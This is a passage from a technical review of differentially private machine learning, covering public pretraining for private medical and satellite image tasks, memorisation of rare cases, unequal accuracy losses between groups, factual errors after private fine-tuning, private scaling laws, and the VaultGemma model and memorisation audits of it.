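On CheXpert, this network beats the pretrained Wide-ResNet of Mokhtari and colleagues by 2.4 points without privacy and by 7.9 points at ε = 1. Most of its advantage therefore appears only under privacy, and it could come from the larger public dataset, the type of network or the larger batches. Berrada and colleagues compare private and ordinary fine-tuning of one pretrained network, which measures the privacy gap but not how much pretraining contributes to the result.

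Good private training also took much more computing. The CheXpert run at ε = 8 needed 42 hours of processor time, compared with about one hour for the run without privacy.

The privacy guarantee in these experiments covers a single X-ray, but CheXpert has about 3.5 per patient. By the simple group privacy formula, ε = 1 per image becomes about 3.5 for the average patient. It is higher for patients with many scans, who are often the sickest.

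### Tumour slides and satellite images

Thaker, Setlur and colleagues are more optimistic about distribution shift in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (NeurIPS 2024). They started from a CLIP model trained on two billion web images and chose three tasks on which its zero-shot accuracy is low. In PatchCamelyon (PCam), the model decides whether a microscope image of lymph node tissue contains a tumour. The other two, fMoW and RESISC45, involve sorting satellite and aerial images into 62 and 45 classes respectively. Only about 0.03% of the web images were of this kind.

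The table gives their accuracies without privacy.

| Task | Zero-shot | Random weights | Pretrained, last layer trained | Pretrained, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCam | 51.2% | 78.2% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| fMoW | 1.6% | 19.7% | 42.1% | 58.2% |
| RESISC45 | 56.3% | 41.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |

With private training, the pretrained model did better than one trained from random weights on every task, by up to 67 percentage points. At small values of ε, private training from scratch reached only about 10% accuracy on the two satellite tasks. On PCam, the only medical task, pretraining added at most about four points with privacy and about five without it. On the satellite tasks it added roughly 40 to 50 points without privacy, so much of the benefit, as on EyePACS, is not specific to private training.

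Thaker and colleagues found that training only the last layer with differential privacy worked better than training all layers, by more than 50 points on RESISC45. Berrada and colleagues found the reverse on X-rays, as did Mokhtari and colleagues on EyePACS, where training all layers gave 80.8% at ε = 8 and training only the last gave 69.1%. Batch size is a likely cause of the disagreement. Thaker and colleagues used batches of only 32, and the resulting noise does the most harm when many weights are trained.

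#### How different the tasks really are

Low zero-shot accuracy is an imperfect sign of distribution shift. It shows that CLIP cannot connect the names of the classes with the right images, but its image features may still separate the classes well. Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, propose a different measure, which they call transfer difficulty:

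100 · (accuracy with all layers trained − accuracy with the last layer trained) / (accuracy with all layers trained).

Both accuracies come from training without privacy. If the pretrained features already suit the task, adapting them adds little and the difficulty is close to zero. Applied to the table above, the formula gives 28 for fMoW, 2 for RESISC45 and slightly less than zero for PCam, so only fMoW is a hard transfer by this measure. For the Wide-ResNet, it gives 13 on CheXpert and 12 on EyePACS. These two figures understate the difficulty because AUC starts from 50% rather than near zero.

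Tobaben and colleagues found that the accuracy of differentially private models falls as transfer difficulty rises. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, using a few labelled images per class. With 100 images per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easy transfer, was above 90% at ε = 1. On SVHN, a harder transfer to photographs of house numbers, it was just over 20% at ε = 2, and even with 500 images per class it remained well below non-private accuracy.

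They also measured how much extra data makes up for the noise. To match a non-private model trained on five or ten images per class, private training needed about 4 to 8 times as many images at ε = 8 and 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1. A task that takes ten labelled scans of each disease without privacy would take 200 to 350 at ε = 1, which is hard to collect for a rare disease. The factor was lowest when they trained only the last layer and highest when they trained all layers, so the need to train more layers to learn new features also increases the data a task requires.

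### The shared-subspace model

To explain how public data can help with a very different task, Thaker and colleagues analyse a simple linear model. Each example consists of d numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random error, so each task is defined by its d weights. They assume that the weights for all tasks, public and private, lie in one k-dimensional subspace, where k is much smaller than d. Within that subspace, the private task can be completely unlike the public ones. In that case, the public data can be used to find the subspace but not to solve the private task.

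The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate the subspace from the public tasks.
2. Project the private examples onto it, which leaves k numbers per example.
3. Fit the k remaining weights with a private form of linear regression.

With n private examples, the excess error is of order

k/n + k²/(ε²n²) + γ²,

apart from logarithms and for private weights of moderate size. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, the second is the cost of privacy, and γ measures the angle between the estimated subspace and the true one. Without public data, d replaces k and the last term disappears.

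For d = 1,000, k = 10, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, knowing the subspace exactly reduces the first term from 0.1 to 0.001 and the second from 0.01 to 0.000001. The model therefore predicts that pretraining on public data makes the task easier with or without privacy, and that it reduces the error added by privacy by an even larger factor.

The γ² term remains however many private examples are used. Estimating the subspace to within γ takes about dk²/γ² public examples. For γ = 0.1 that is ten million, and an error of 0.01 still remains. Thaker and colleagues prove that no private algorithm can do substantially better if its answer has to stay within the estimated subspace. Training a classifier on frozen features has the same kind of limit. On CheXpert, frozen ImageNet features reached 75.9% without privacy, while training all layers gave 87.6%. Training the other layers avoids the limit but requires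 adding noise to them too, and the theoretical model does not cover that choice.

The assumption of a shared subspace is hard to check on real networks. Thaker and colleagues show that CLIP's features for PCam images vary mostly in a few directions, and that a linear classifier trained on these features works well. This makes a small subspace plausible for PCam but does not establish that tasks in general share one. The public tasks must also be diverse enough to cover the whole subspace. If no public task depends on the faint textures that distinguish one lung disease from another, the model may never learn to represent them during pretraining.

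### Results across clinical studies

In *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies that had appeared by March 2025. They conclude that performance usually remains clinically acceptable at ε of about 10, especially for medical images, but often falls substantially at ε of about 1, particularly with small or varied datasets. The table gives some of the results they collected, with each study's ε in brackets.

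| Data and measure | No privacy | Looser budget | Stricter budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 89.7% | 87.4% (7.9) | 84.0% (0.5) |
| Abdominal CT scans, AUC | 99.7% | 99.3% (8) | 92.0% (0.5) |
| Brain MRI scans, accuracy | 90.1% | 90% (10) | 81.6% (1) |
| Speech disorders, accuracy | 99.1% | 95% (7.5) | 88.3% (0.9) |
| Skin photographs, accuracy | 69.1% | 61% (10) | 43% (3) |

Accuracy losses are much larger for skin photographs than for CT scans, although skin photographs look more like web images. Dataset size and task difficulty evidently matter too, along with resemblance to public data. Some of the differences are also noise. In one study of tissue images, accuracy was 81% at ε = 2.9 but 78% at ε = 10, although the looser privacy guarantee should allow higher accuracy.

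The review describes pretraining as consistently helpful and often necessary. In one X-ray study, private networks trained from random weights failed to learn useful features, but pretrained ones kept a high accuracy. For speech disorders, pretraining on general speech helped even though the two kinds of speech differ. But the review does not tabulate results with and without pretraining, so readers cannot tell from its figures how much of the accuracy gap public data closed. Many of the studies also leave out δ or the accounting method.

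### Pretraining on X-rays instead of photographs

A hospital can avoid much of the distribution shift if another hospital has released similar images. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, compared five sets of starting weights for a network with about 50 million weights. They fine-tuned it on each of five chest X-ray datasets from four countries, totaling 591,884 images, to detect the same four conditions or their absence.

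Two of the starting models were pretrained on photographs, one on labelled ImageNet images and the other, DINOv3, on 1.7 billion unlabelled web images. Two more were pretrained on 153,255 labelled X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, one with ordinary training and the other with DP-SGD. The table gives the AUC averaged over the five datasets.

| Starting weights | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 9 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
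| Random | 52.1% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| ImageNet | 66.8% | 72.6% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3 | 73.2% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| X-rays, ordinary pretraining | 82.1% | 83.0% | 87.1% |
| X-rays, private pretraining | 77.2% | 77.9% | 84.4% |

Without privacy, pretraining on X-rays is less than three points better than pretraining on ImageNet, but at ε ≤ 1 it is 15.3 points better. The difference was largest on the smallest dataset (12,000 training images), where AUC was 90.5% with X-ray pretraining and 59.4% with ImageNet. Closely matched public data seem to help most under strict privacy, when the model can learn least from the sensitive data. DP-MixMin's gains from choosing relevant X-ray labels, described in the previous section, are consistent with this.

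The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The models pretrained on X-rays had already learned to detect the same findings and kept their trained last layer, so they could already classify the images when private training began. In seven of the 100 private runs, the model performed best after the first pass through the data, and all seven had started from X-ray pretraining. The public data matched both the type of image and the task, which is more favourable than matching the type of image alone.

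The models pretrained on photographs may also have had unsuitable training settings. On CheXpert, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' ImageNet network lost 14.6 points when trained privately at ε ≤ 1, while Berrada and colleagues' photograph-trained network lost 3.6 points at ε = 1. The two studies used different test images and partly different conditions, but that hardly explains a fourfold difference in loss. On the two datasets where Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried LoRA, it raised the ImageNet model's AUC by 10 points on average and the X-ray model's by 2.6. Part of the X-ray model's 15-point advantage therefore comes from how they fine-tuned the networks. Even with the best of their methods, the ImageNet model stayed 1.2 to 14.8 points behind the X-ray model.

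The X-ray model, fine-tuned with LoRA at ε ≤ 1, reached 92.5% on the smallest dataset and 81.0% on CheXpert. These scores were 1.8 and 2.5 points lower than when all its weights were fine-tuned without differential privacy.

To test performance on unfamiliar hospitals, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, trained on the other four and measured AUC on the one left out. At ε ≤ 1, the model pretrained on X-rays averaged 76.5% and the one pretrained on ImageNet averaged 62.9%. ImageNet pretraining was slightly ahead only on a German dataset that comes mainly from intensive care, with 67.4% against 66.2%. The pretraining X-rays came from emergency patients, so even images of the same body part may match poorly if they come from a different kind of ward.

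The X-rays used for pretraining are themselves patient data, and private pretraining protects each of them with a guarantee of ε = 7.93. This protection lowers AUC by about five points under private fine-tuning. The model still outperformed ImageNet pretraining in all 20 combinations of dataset and privacy budget, and DINOv3 in 18.

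## Losses that average accuracy does not show

The scores in the previous sections are averages over many test examples. A private model that scores two points lower on average may do slightly worse on everything, or it may match the non-private model on common cases and fail on rare ones. Differential privacy makes the second outcome likely, because a model can learn a rare case only from the few examples that contain it, and the guarantee limits how much each example can influence the model.

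### Why rare cases require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class in a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations. Bird photographs, for instance, show many species, close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail.

In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Learning the label of such an example helps with later cases of the same kind if its subpopulation makes up about one in n of all cases, but gains almost nothing if the example is an outlier that will hardly ever recur. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish these two possibilities from a single example, so it has to learn the labels of the outliers as well to get the useful ones right.

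Feldman counts a label as memorised if a model trained with the example usually predicts it correctly and a model trained without the example usually does not. In one calculation there are 50,000 subpopulations. The second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

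Differential privacy directly limits this kind of memorisation. Suppose a rare example could have any of ten labels, and the rest of the data gives no information about which is right. A model trained without the example is right 10% of the time. Including the example can multiply that probability by at most e^ε (ignoring δ), which gives a limit of 27% at ε = 1. With two such examples the limit rises to 74%, and with three the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the model. At ε = 8 this happens with a single example. At the privacy budgets most studies use, the definition alone therefore does not prevent a model from learning rare cases.

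### A condition seen five times

DP-SGD can be more restrictive than the definition of differential privacy requires. Suppose five X-rays in a training set of 223,000 show the same rare condition, and a hospital trains with the settings that Berrada and colleagues used on CheXpert. With batches of 4,096, each image is used in about 1.8% of the steps. In the best case, the five gradients always have the full clipped length C and point in the same direction. Over T steps they add up to 5 · 0.018 · T · C, while the noise in that direction adds up to about σC√T. The table gives the ratio of the gradient total to the noise for groups of different sizes.

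| X-rays showing the condition | ε = 1 (375 steps, σ = 1.64) | ε = 8 (3,000 steps, σ = 0.91) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 11 | 55 |
| 5,000 | 1,100 | 5,500 |

If a condition appears in only five training images, their combined signal at ε = 1 is at best about as strong as the noise, so the model may learn nothing reliable about the condition. The signal from a condition that appears in 5,000 images can be about a thousand times stronger than the noise. If the rare condition is equally rare among test images, missing it every time lowers accuracy by about 0.002 percentage points, which is too small a drop to show up on any benchmark.

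Larger groups can also lose different amounts of accuracy if they contain many rare subpopulations. Feldman works through a dataset with 50,000 examples from one group and 10,000 from another, with each group spread over 5,000 subpopulations. A limit on memorisation equivalent to ε ≈ 1.8 lowers average accuracy by less than two points, but the loss is about 1.5 points for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller one.

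Experiments support the basic argument. Feldman and Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from image datasets significantly lowered accuracy, and that some of these examples mattered mainly for one similar-looking test image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts both studies as support but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of familiar features.

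### Unequal losses between groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, compared private and ordinary models on data in which one group was deliberately kept small. For gender classification, they used 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones. To classify tweets as positive or negative, they used 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. In both experiments, private training lowered accuracy more for the small group. On wildlife photographs at ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes but did much worse on most small ones. Both models recognised reptiles well, although that class was also small.

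The pattern was less clear in a language model trained on Reddit posts. The private model did worse than the ordinary model for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as well for users with larger vocabularies, and better for users with very small vocabularies.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov investigated the cause of these losses on the MNIST digits by cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Without privacy, the network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s, a digit it rarely confuses with 8. At ε = 6.23, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s. With clipping alone or noise alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so most of the loss came from combining the two. When they kept only 50 images of 8s, the private network did not learn the digit at all.

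The network was most often wrong about the 8s, so they had the longest gradients. During private training, the average gradient of the 8s had a length of 110 to 170 before clipping, compared with 11 to 23 for the common digits. Clipping shortens all of these gradients to 1, which removes the extra influence the 8s would need to make up for their small number. The noise then obscures much of the influence they have left.

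Privacy does not seem to require a loss this large. By the calculation in the table above, the combined signal from 500 images under these settings could be about 300 times as strong as the noise. The batches held only 256 images, which is small for private training. Larger batches narrowed the gap, though at a higher ε. Public pretraining did not prevent unequal losses in the face and wildlife models, which both started from ImageNet weights.

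### Smaller differences in better-trained models

Berrada and colleagues tested whether better private training would reduce these differences. They used their pretrained chest X-ray models from the previous section, at ε = 8, and grouped the MIMIC-CXR patients by combinations of age, sex and race. For each group, they measured how far its AUC fell below the AUC for all patients, averaged over 20 training runs.

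The average difference between the private models' shortfalls and those of the ordinary models was close to zero for groups of every size, although it varied more for small groups. Berrada and colleagues found the same on CheXpert, at smaller values of ε, and in models trained from scratch on datasets from earlier studies, which had reported gaps of about 7 to 20 points. They conclude that differential privacy does not inherently cause large gaps. Good training settings probably explain part of the finding, since it also held for models without pretraining.

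Equal shortfalls do not mean the models are fair. Earlier work that Berrada and colleagues cite found that ordinary X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients and in patients under 20. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a hospital that uses one threshold for everyone could miss more disease in some groups.

These results are compatible with Feldman's argument. Pneumonia looks much the same in patients of different races, so a model can learn to recognise it in a small demographic group from other patients' X-rays. It cannot do that for a condition that appears in only five images and resembles nothing else. Berrada and colleagues caution that groups below some minimum size may lose more accuracy than the groups they tested.

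Later work still finds losses in rare classes and, as Rehn and colleagues did, in difficult ones. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Prototypes for Imbalanced Transfer Learning* (2025), described imbalanced data as a weak point of methods based on DP-SGD. The usual remedies are to train on rare examples more often or give them more weight, but both increase each rare example's influence and so require more noise or a larger privacy budget.

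Wahdany and colleagues avoid gradient training. One version of their method uses a public network to turn each private image into a list of features, averages these lists within each class and adds noise once. A new image gets the label of the class with the nearest average. The method computes each average separately, so large classes cannot outweigh small ones. However, the noise in an average is inversely proportional to the number of images, so a class of 10 gets 100 times as much as a class of 1,000. A second version picks a public image to represent each class, choosing at random but favouring images similar to that class's private ones. Wahdany and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on imbalanced data, but their datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and photographs of food, show things that public networks already recognise well.

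### False statements about new facts

For a language model, a rare case can be a fact that only one or two documents mention. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh and colleagues tested whether private fine-tuning makes a model state more falsehoods. They used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model whose pretraining data end in 2020, on Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI topics and 231 on science, all written after that date, along with 20,000 other articles.

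They then gave the model a title and had it write the article. A second language model split the text into single claims and checked each against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the real article supported. The last column covers 250 older articles that were not in the fine-tuning data but that GPT-J had probably seen in pretraining.

| Model | New AI topics | New science topics | Older topics |
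|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% | 30.6% |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9% | 52.1% | 29.7% |

On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning added 4.8 points to the original model's score. Fine-tuning at ε = 16 added 0.9 points, and at ε = 8 the score fell slightly below the original, possibly by chance. A fairer baseline may be a model fine-tuned without privacy on older articles only, which had learned the format but none of the new facts. It scored 30.3%. Against this baseline, the new articles added 7.4 points without privacy, 3.5 at ε = 16 and 1.3 at ε = 8.

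The private models sometimes gave elaborate wrong answers. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google, the ordinary model correctly described it as a model but wrongly said it generated molecular structures. Both private models repeatedly described it as a video game, and the one at ε = 16 made up weapons and two types of enemies.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Most differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant, but the difference at ε = 16 on AI topics was not when the test compared topics instead of individual texts. An appendix reports that private models trained only on older articles scored 36.7% and 37.4% on AI topics, higher than the private models trained on the new articles. If these scores are right, other differences between training runs matter about as much as privacy. But the table that contains them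 has errors, since some of its averages are higher than its quartiles allow.

#### Human ratings

Five computer science students checked the claims in 30 of the AI articles, comparing the ordinary model with the one at ε = 16. Both models had automatic scores of at least 50% on half of these articles and below 50% on the other half.

| | No privacy | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring texts: true claims | 51% | 43% |
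| Higher-scoring texts: claims supported by the article | 54% | 32% |
| Lower-scoring texts: true claims | 18% | 17% |
| Lower-scoring texts: claims supported by the article | 19% | 9% |

The students found fewer supported claims in the private model's texts even where the automatic scores fell in the same range. They also agreed less with the automatic checker on those texts, so the automatic scores may understate the harm. The sample was only 30 articles, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

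The private model's texts contained more false claims than the ordinary model's but often had lower perplexity, so perplexity did not reveal the problem. A model can learn to write fluently in the style of an encyclopaedia without learning the facts.

#### Flatter predictions

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise makes a model less certain of the next token. They counted how many tokens it takes to cover 90% of the model's probability, and found that the private models needed more, with the largest number at ε = 8. Wrong continuations may therefore be more likely.

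The private models' predictions were also flatter on older topics, but false claims did not increase there. On those topics, the private and ordinary models had more of their likely tokens in common. At ε = 16, about 71% of the tokens in at least one model's top 90% were in both, compared with 62% on new topics. This is consistent with the explanation that flatter predictions cause the false statements, but the experiment does not prove it.

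#### How often a fact must recur

A separate experiment trained the smallest GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a country called Zephyria. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. A fact counted as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

Without privacy, the model could learn a fact that appeared once per pass through the training data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts. A GPT-2 trained from random weights learned none even at ε = 108, so pretraining made new facts easier to learn.

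These thresholds probably do not apply to larger datasets. Each pass contained only about 580 sentences, in batches of 64, which is very unfavourable for DP-SGD. The guarantee at ε = 13 allows a model to learn a sentence that occurs 60 times, because each copy counts as a separate record, so the training method lost more than privacy required, as it did with the handwritten 8s.

### What public pretraining hides

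On older topics, the four scores in the table of Wikipedia results are within about one point of each other. The noise in private fine-tuning left the knowledge from public pretraining largely intact, but the private models learned little of what was new. Fine-tuning did change them, since their training loss fell and their predictions moved away from those of the original GPT-J. They seem to have learned general features of the articles better than the specific facts.

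Google trained VaultGemma with DP from the start, without public pretraining. It scored 39.5% on the science topics, while Gemma 2 2B, a model about twice its size trained on the same data mixture, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, before any of these articles existed, scored 39.1%.

Public data can raise a private model's score without helping it learn patterns specific to the sensitive data. Suppose five of every 100 cases at a hospital are of kinds found only in its records. A pretrained model gets none of these five right, a model with ordinary fine-tuning gets three, and one with private fine-tuning gets one. All three do equally well on the other 95. Private fine-tuning then scores only two percentage points below ordinary fine-tuning, but it loses two thirds of the improvement that the hospital's records could have provided.

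## Released models and products trained with differential privacy

A developer who wants the guarantee to cover the pretraining data as well has to use DP-SGD from the first step. For a language model, such a run costs too much to repeat with different settings, so before training VaultGemma, Google's researchers worked out how to predict the outcome of a large private run from many cheaper ones.

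### Scaling laws for private pretraining

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. Developers use it to decide how to split a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training text. For ordinary language models, a common rule is to train on about 20 tokens of text per weight. McKenna and colleagues looked for scaling laws for training with DP, where the privacy budget and the number of people in the dataset also limit what a model can learn.

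They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, in sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They tried 18 noise-batch ratios and three learning rates for each size, and recorded the loss every 100 steps for 128,000 steps. They used these measurements to fit a function that gives the loss for any model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio within the tested range, and extrapolated it to longer runs.

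All the runs could use batches of only 1,024 examples because McKenna and colleagues assumed that the privacy budget and the batch size affect the loss almost entirely through the noise-batch ratio. Under that assumption, training with batches of 1,024 and very little noise gives practically no privacy, but it should show how well a model would learn with VaultGemma's batches of 518,000, using about a five-hundredth of the computation per step.

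To find the best settings for a real run, a developer then proceeds as follows:

1. Fix ε, the number of people in the dataset and the amount of computing.
2. List the combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that use exactly this much computing, which is about 6 × weights × tokens processed.
3. For each combination, calculate the noise-batch ratio that the privacy budget requires.
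4. Look up the predicted loss and choose the combination with the lowest.

The best private models were at least ten times smaller than the best non-private ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for instance, the best private model has about 100 million weights and the best non-private one has about 10 billion. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private run uses roughly 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight, compared with 20 for non-private training. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no useful guarantee against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to weights behaves more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for non-private training.

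The second main finding is that extra computing stops helping past some point. The table gives the lowest loss that McKenna and colleagues predict at that point, with the size of the best model in brackets. Each person contributes one sequence, and lower loss is better.

| People in the dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 (5 million weights) | 4.62 (19 million) | 3.61 (17 million) |
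| 10 million | 3.73 (17 million) | 2.81 (49 million) | 2.15 (70 million) |
| 100 million | 2.26 (130 million) | 1.66 (330 million) | 1.32 (330 million) |
| 1 billion | 1.36 (330 million) | 1.23 (330 million) | 1.22 (330 million) |

With ten million people and ε = 1, the loss levels off at 3.73, and no amount of hardware lowers it much further, because noise soon limits the benefit of any extra computing. Larger batches eventually need proportionally more noise, more steps use up the privacy budget, and a larger model receives a longer noise vector. In the table, having ten times as many people lowers the loss a great deal, almost as much as making ε sixteen times as large.

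Compute and privacy budget therefore have to grow together to keep reducing the noise-batch ratio at a steady rate. Raising only one of them brings diminishing returns.

Poorly chosen settings waste computing. McKenna and colleagues compared their best configuration with three plausible alternatives for training on data from ten million people. One alternative, a model with 335 million weights, was close to what the usual rule for non-private training recommends, and it did very badly at most privacy budgets. The best configuration matched the strongest alternative with a fifth of the computing. Settings don't have to be exactly optimal, since many combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps come within 1% of the lowest loss.

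The small-batch shortcut has weaknesses. At higher noise-batch ratios, smaller batches unexpectedly reached a lower loss than larger ones at the same ratio, and McKenna and colleagues could not explain why. Their runs also hardly repeated any text, but the predictions are often for runs that would repeat it many times. The best run for ten million people at ε = 1 processes 750 million sequences, so it would use each person's data about 75 times. The prediction fits that case only if each person can supply new text every time. With a single sequence per person, the loss would probably be higher. All the experiments used one type of model and one dataset, and none covered private fine-tuning.

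### VaultGemma

VaultGemma was a direct test of these predictions at a larger scale. Google first refined the method, for example by trying seven learning rates for each configuration and estimating the best one. According to the *VaultGemma* report, the final loss was within 1% of the prediction, which suggests that the method is accurate enough for planning models of this size.

The model has one billion weights and an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The developers kept the sequences short to free computing power for larger batches.

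The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion, which is 53,000 tokens per weight. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, the same amount of computing would have trained a model with about 50 billion weights. Much of what Google gave up for privacy was therefore the chance to train this larger model.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and SIQA consists of questions about social situations. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. In TriviaQA, it must recall facts without being given answer options.

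| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | SIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | 51.8% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3% | 61.0% | 49.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) | 51.1% | 47.9% | – | 6.0% |

The *VaultGemma* announcement puts the model roughly five years behind models trained without differential privacy. GPT-2, released in 2019, six years before VaultGemma, scores nine points higher on HellaSwag but lower on TriviaQA. The small difference on SIQA is not very informative, because guessing among its three options gives 33%.

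VaultGemma falls furthest behind Gemma 3 on TriviaQA, where it answers fewer than a third as many questions correctly. This fits its poor results on the factual claims in the previous section. However, Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so the gaps in the table are larger than privacy alone would cause. Isolating the effect of privacy would require training the same one-billion-weight model on the same data without clipping or noise.

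No larger language model pretrained with DP appears to have come out since VaultGemma. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first language model of its size trained this way, but it fine-tunes an existing code-completion model rather than pretraining one. Google has also shifted its focus towards fine-tuning. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha presented VaultGemma as proof that the company's software works at scale, then showed how businesses can use the software to fine-tune models privately on their own records.

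### Can both memorisation tests be right?

Google tested VaultGemma on a million training passages and found no memorisation, whereas Diwan and colleagues got it to complete 7.6% of their passages exactly. They differed mainly in how they chose the passages. Google drew its passages evenly from the training data, so most of them probably occurred there only once or a few times. Diwan and colleagues used only passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. By the group privacy rule, the guarantee for a text with five copies weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 10, which permits a model to learn the text.

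The choice of passages can explain the difference between the two results only if such passages are very rare in VaultGemma's training data. If they made up one in 1,000 of the passages in Google's sample and the model completed 7.6% of them, the test would have found about 76 exact copies, but it found none. They could be rare enough in a corpus of 13 trillion tokens, particularly if the model mostly reproduces text with far more than five copies. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur hundreds of times on the web.

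Outsiders can't check this, because Google has not released the training data. They don't know whether a given passage occurs in it, or how often. Some of the 7.6% may also be good guesses, as the first section explained.

Diwan and colleagues varied the test in several ways, and VaultGemma reproduced less than the ordinary models each time.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the next 50 tokens | 7.6% | 10.9% |
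| Nearly exact copy (less than 10% changed) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Exact copy in at least one of five attempts | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Exact copy of the next 75 tokens | 4.3% | 7.8% |

Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more, so DP may not explain the whole difference. Llama 3.2 1B, which is close to VaultGemma in size but was trained on different data, completed 10.7% of the passages exactly. Private training seems to have reduced the copying of frequent text by about 30%, which is modest compared with the protection it gives to text that occurs once.

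In a separate test, Diwan and colleagues asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. They could match some of the information in 2 of 200 answers to a real person. Without the training data, they could not tell whether the model had memorised these details or generated them from common patterns. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### Fine-tuning VaultGemma on new secrets

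VaultGemma's guarantee covers its pretraining data but not data that a company adds later. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how easily such data can be extracted from VaultGemma and three other small models. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on about 75,000 ordinary examples mixed with 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether it produced that address or number.

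Without privacy, the share of secrets leaked depended heavily on how often they were repeated and on the model. Gemma 2 2B leaked 47% of the secrets that occurred five times and 88% of those that occurred ten times. VaultGemma leaked 6.3% at 20 copies and 45.8% at 50, while Gemma 3 1B leaked 7.7% and 61.7%. VaultGemma leaked the least at 50 copies, but private pretraining may not be the reason. It also learned the ordinary tasks less well than the others, and a model that learns less from its training data has less to leak.

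Clipping without noise was an unreliable defence. It delayed leaks in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, hardly changed VaultGemma's leakage at 50 copies, and increased Gemma 3 1B's leakage from 61.7% to 83.3%. With DP-SGD at ε = 5 for each example, none of the four models leaked a secret in 9,600 attempts.

Training with differential privacy greatly reduced accuracy, especially for VaultGemma. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, where guessing scores 33%, and on sorting AG News articles into four topics, where guessing scores 25%.

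| Model | MNLI, no privacy | MNLI, ε = 5 | AG News, no privacy | AG News, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 73.8% | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 47.4% | 89.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 58.0% | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| VaultGemma | 54.1% | 32.4% | 88.7% | 47.8% |

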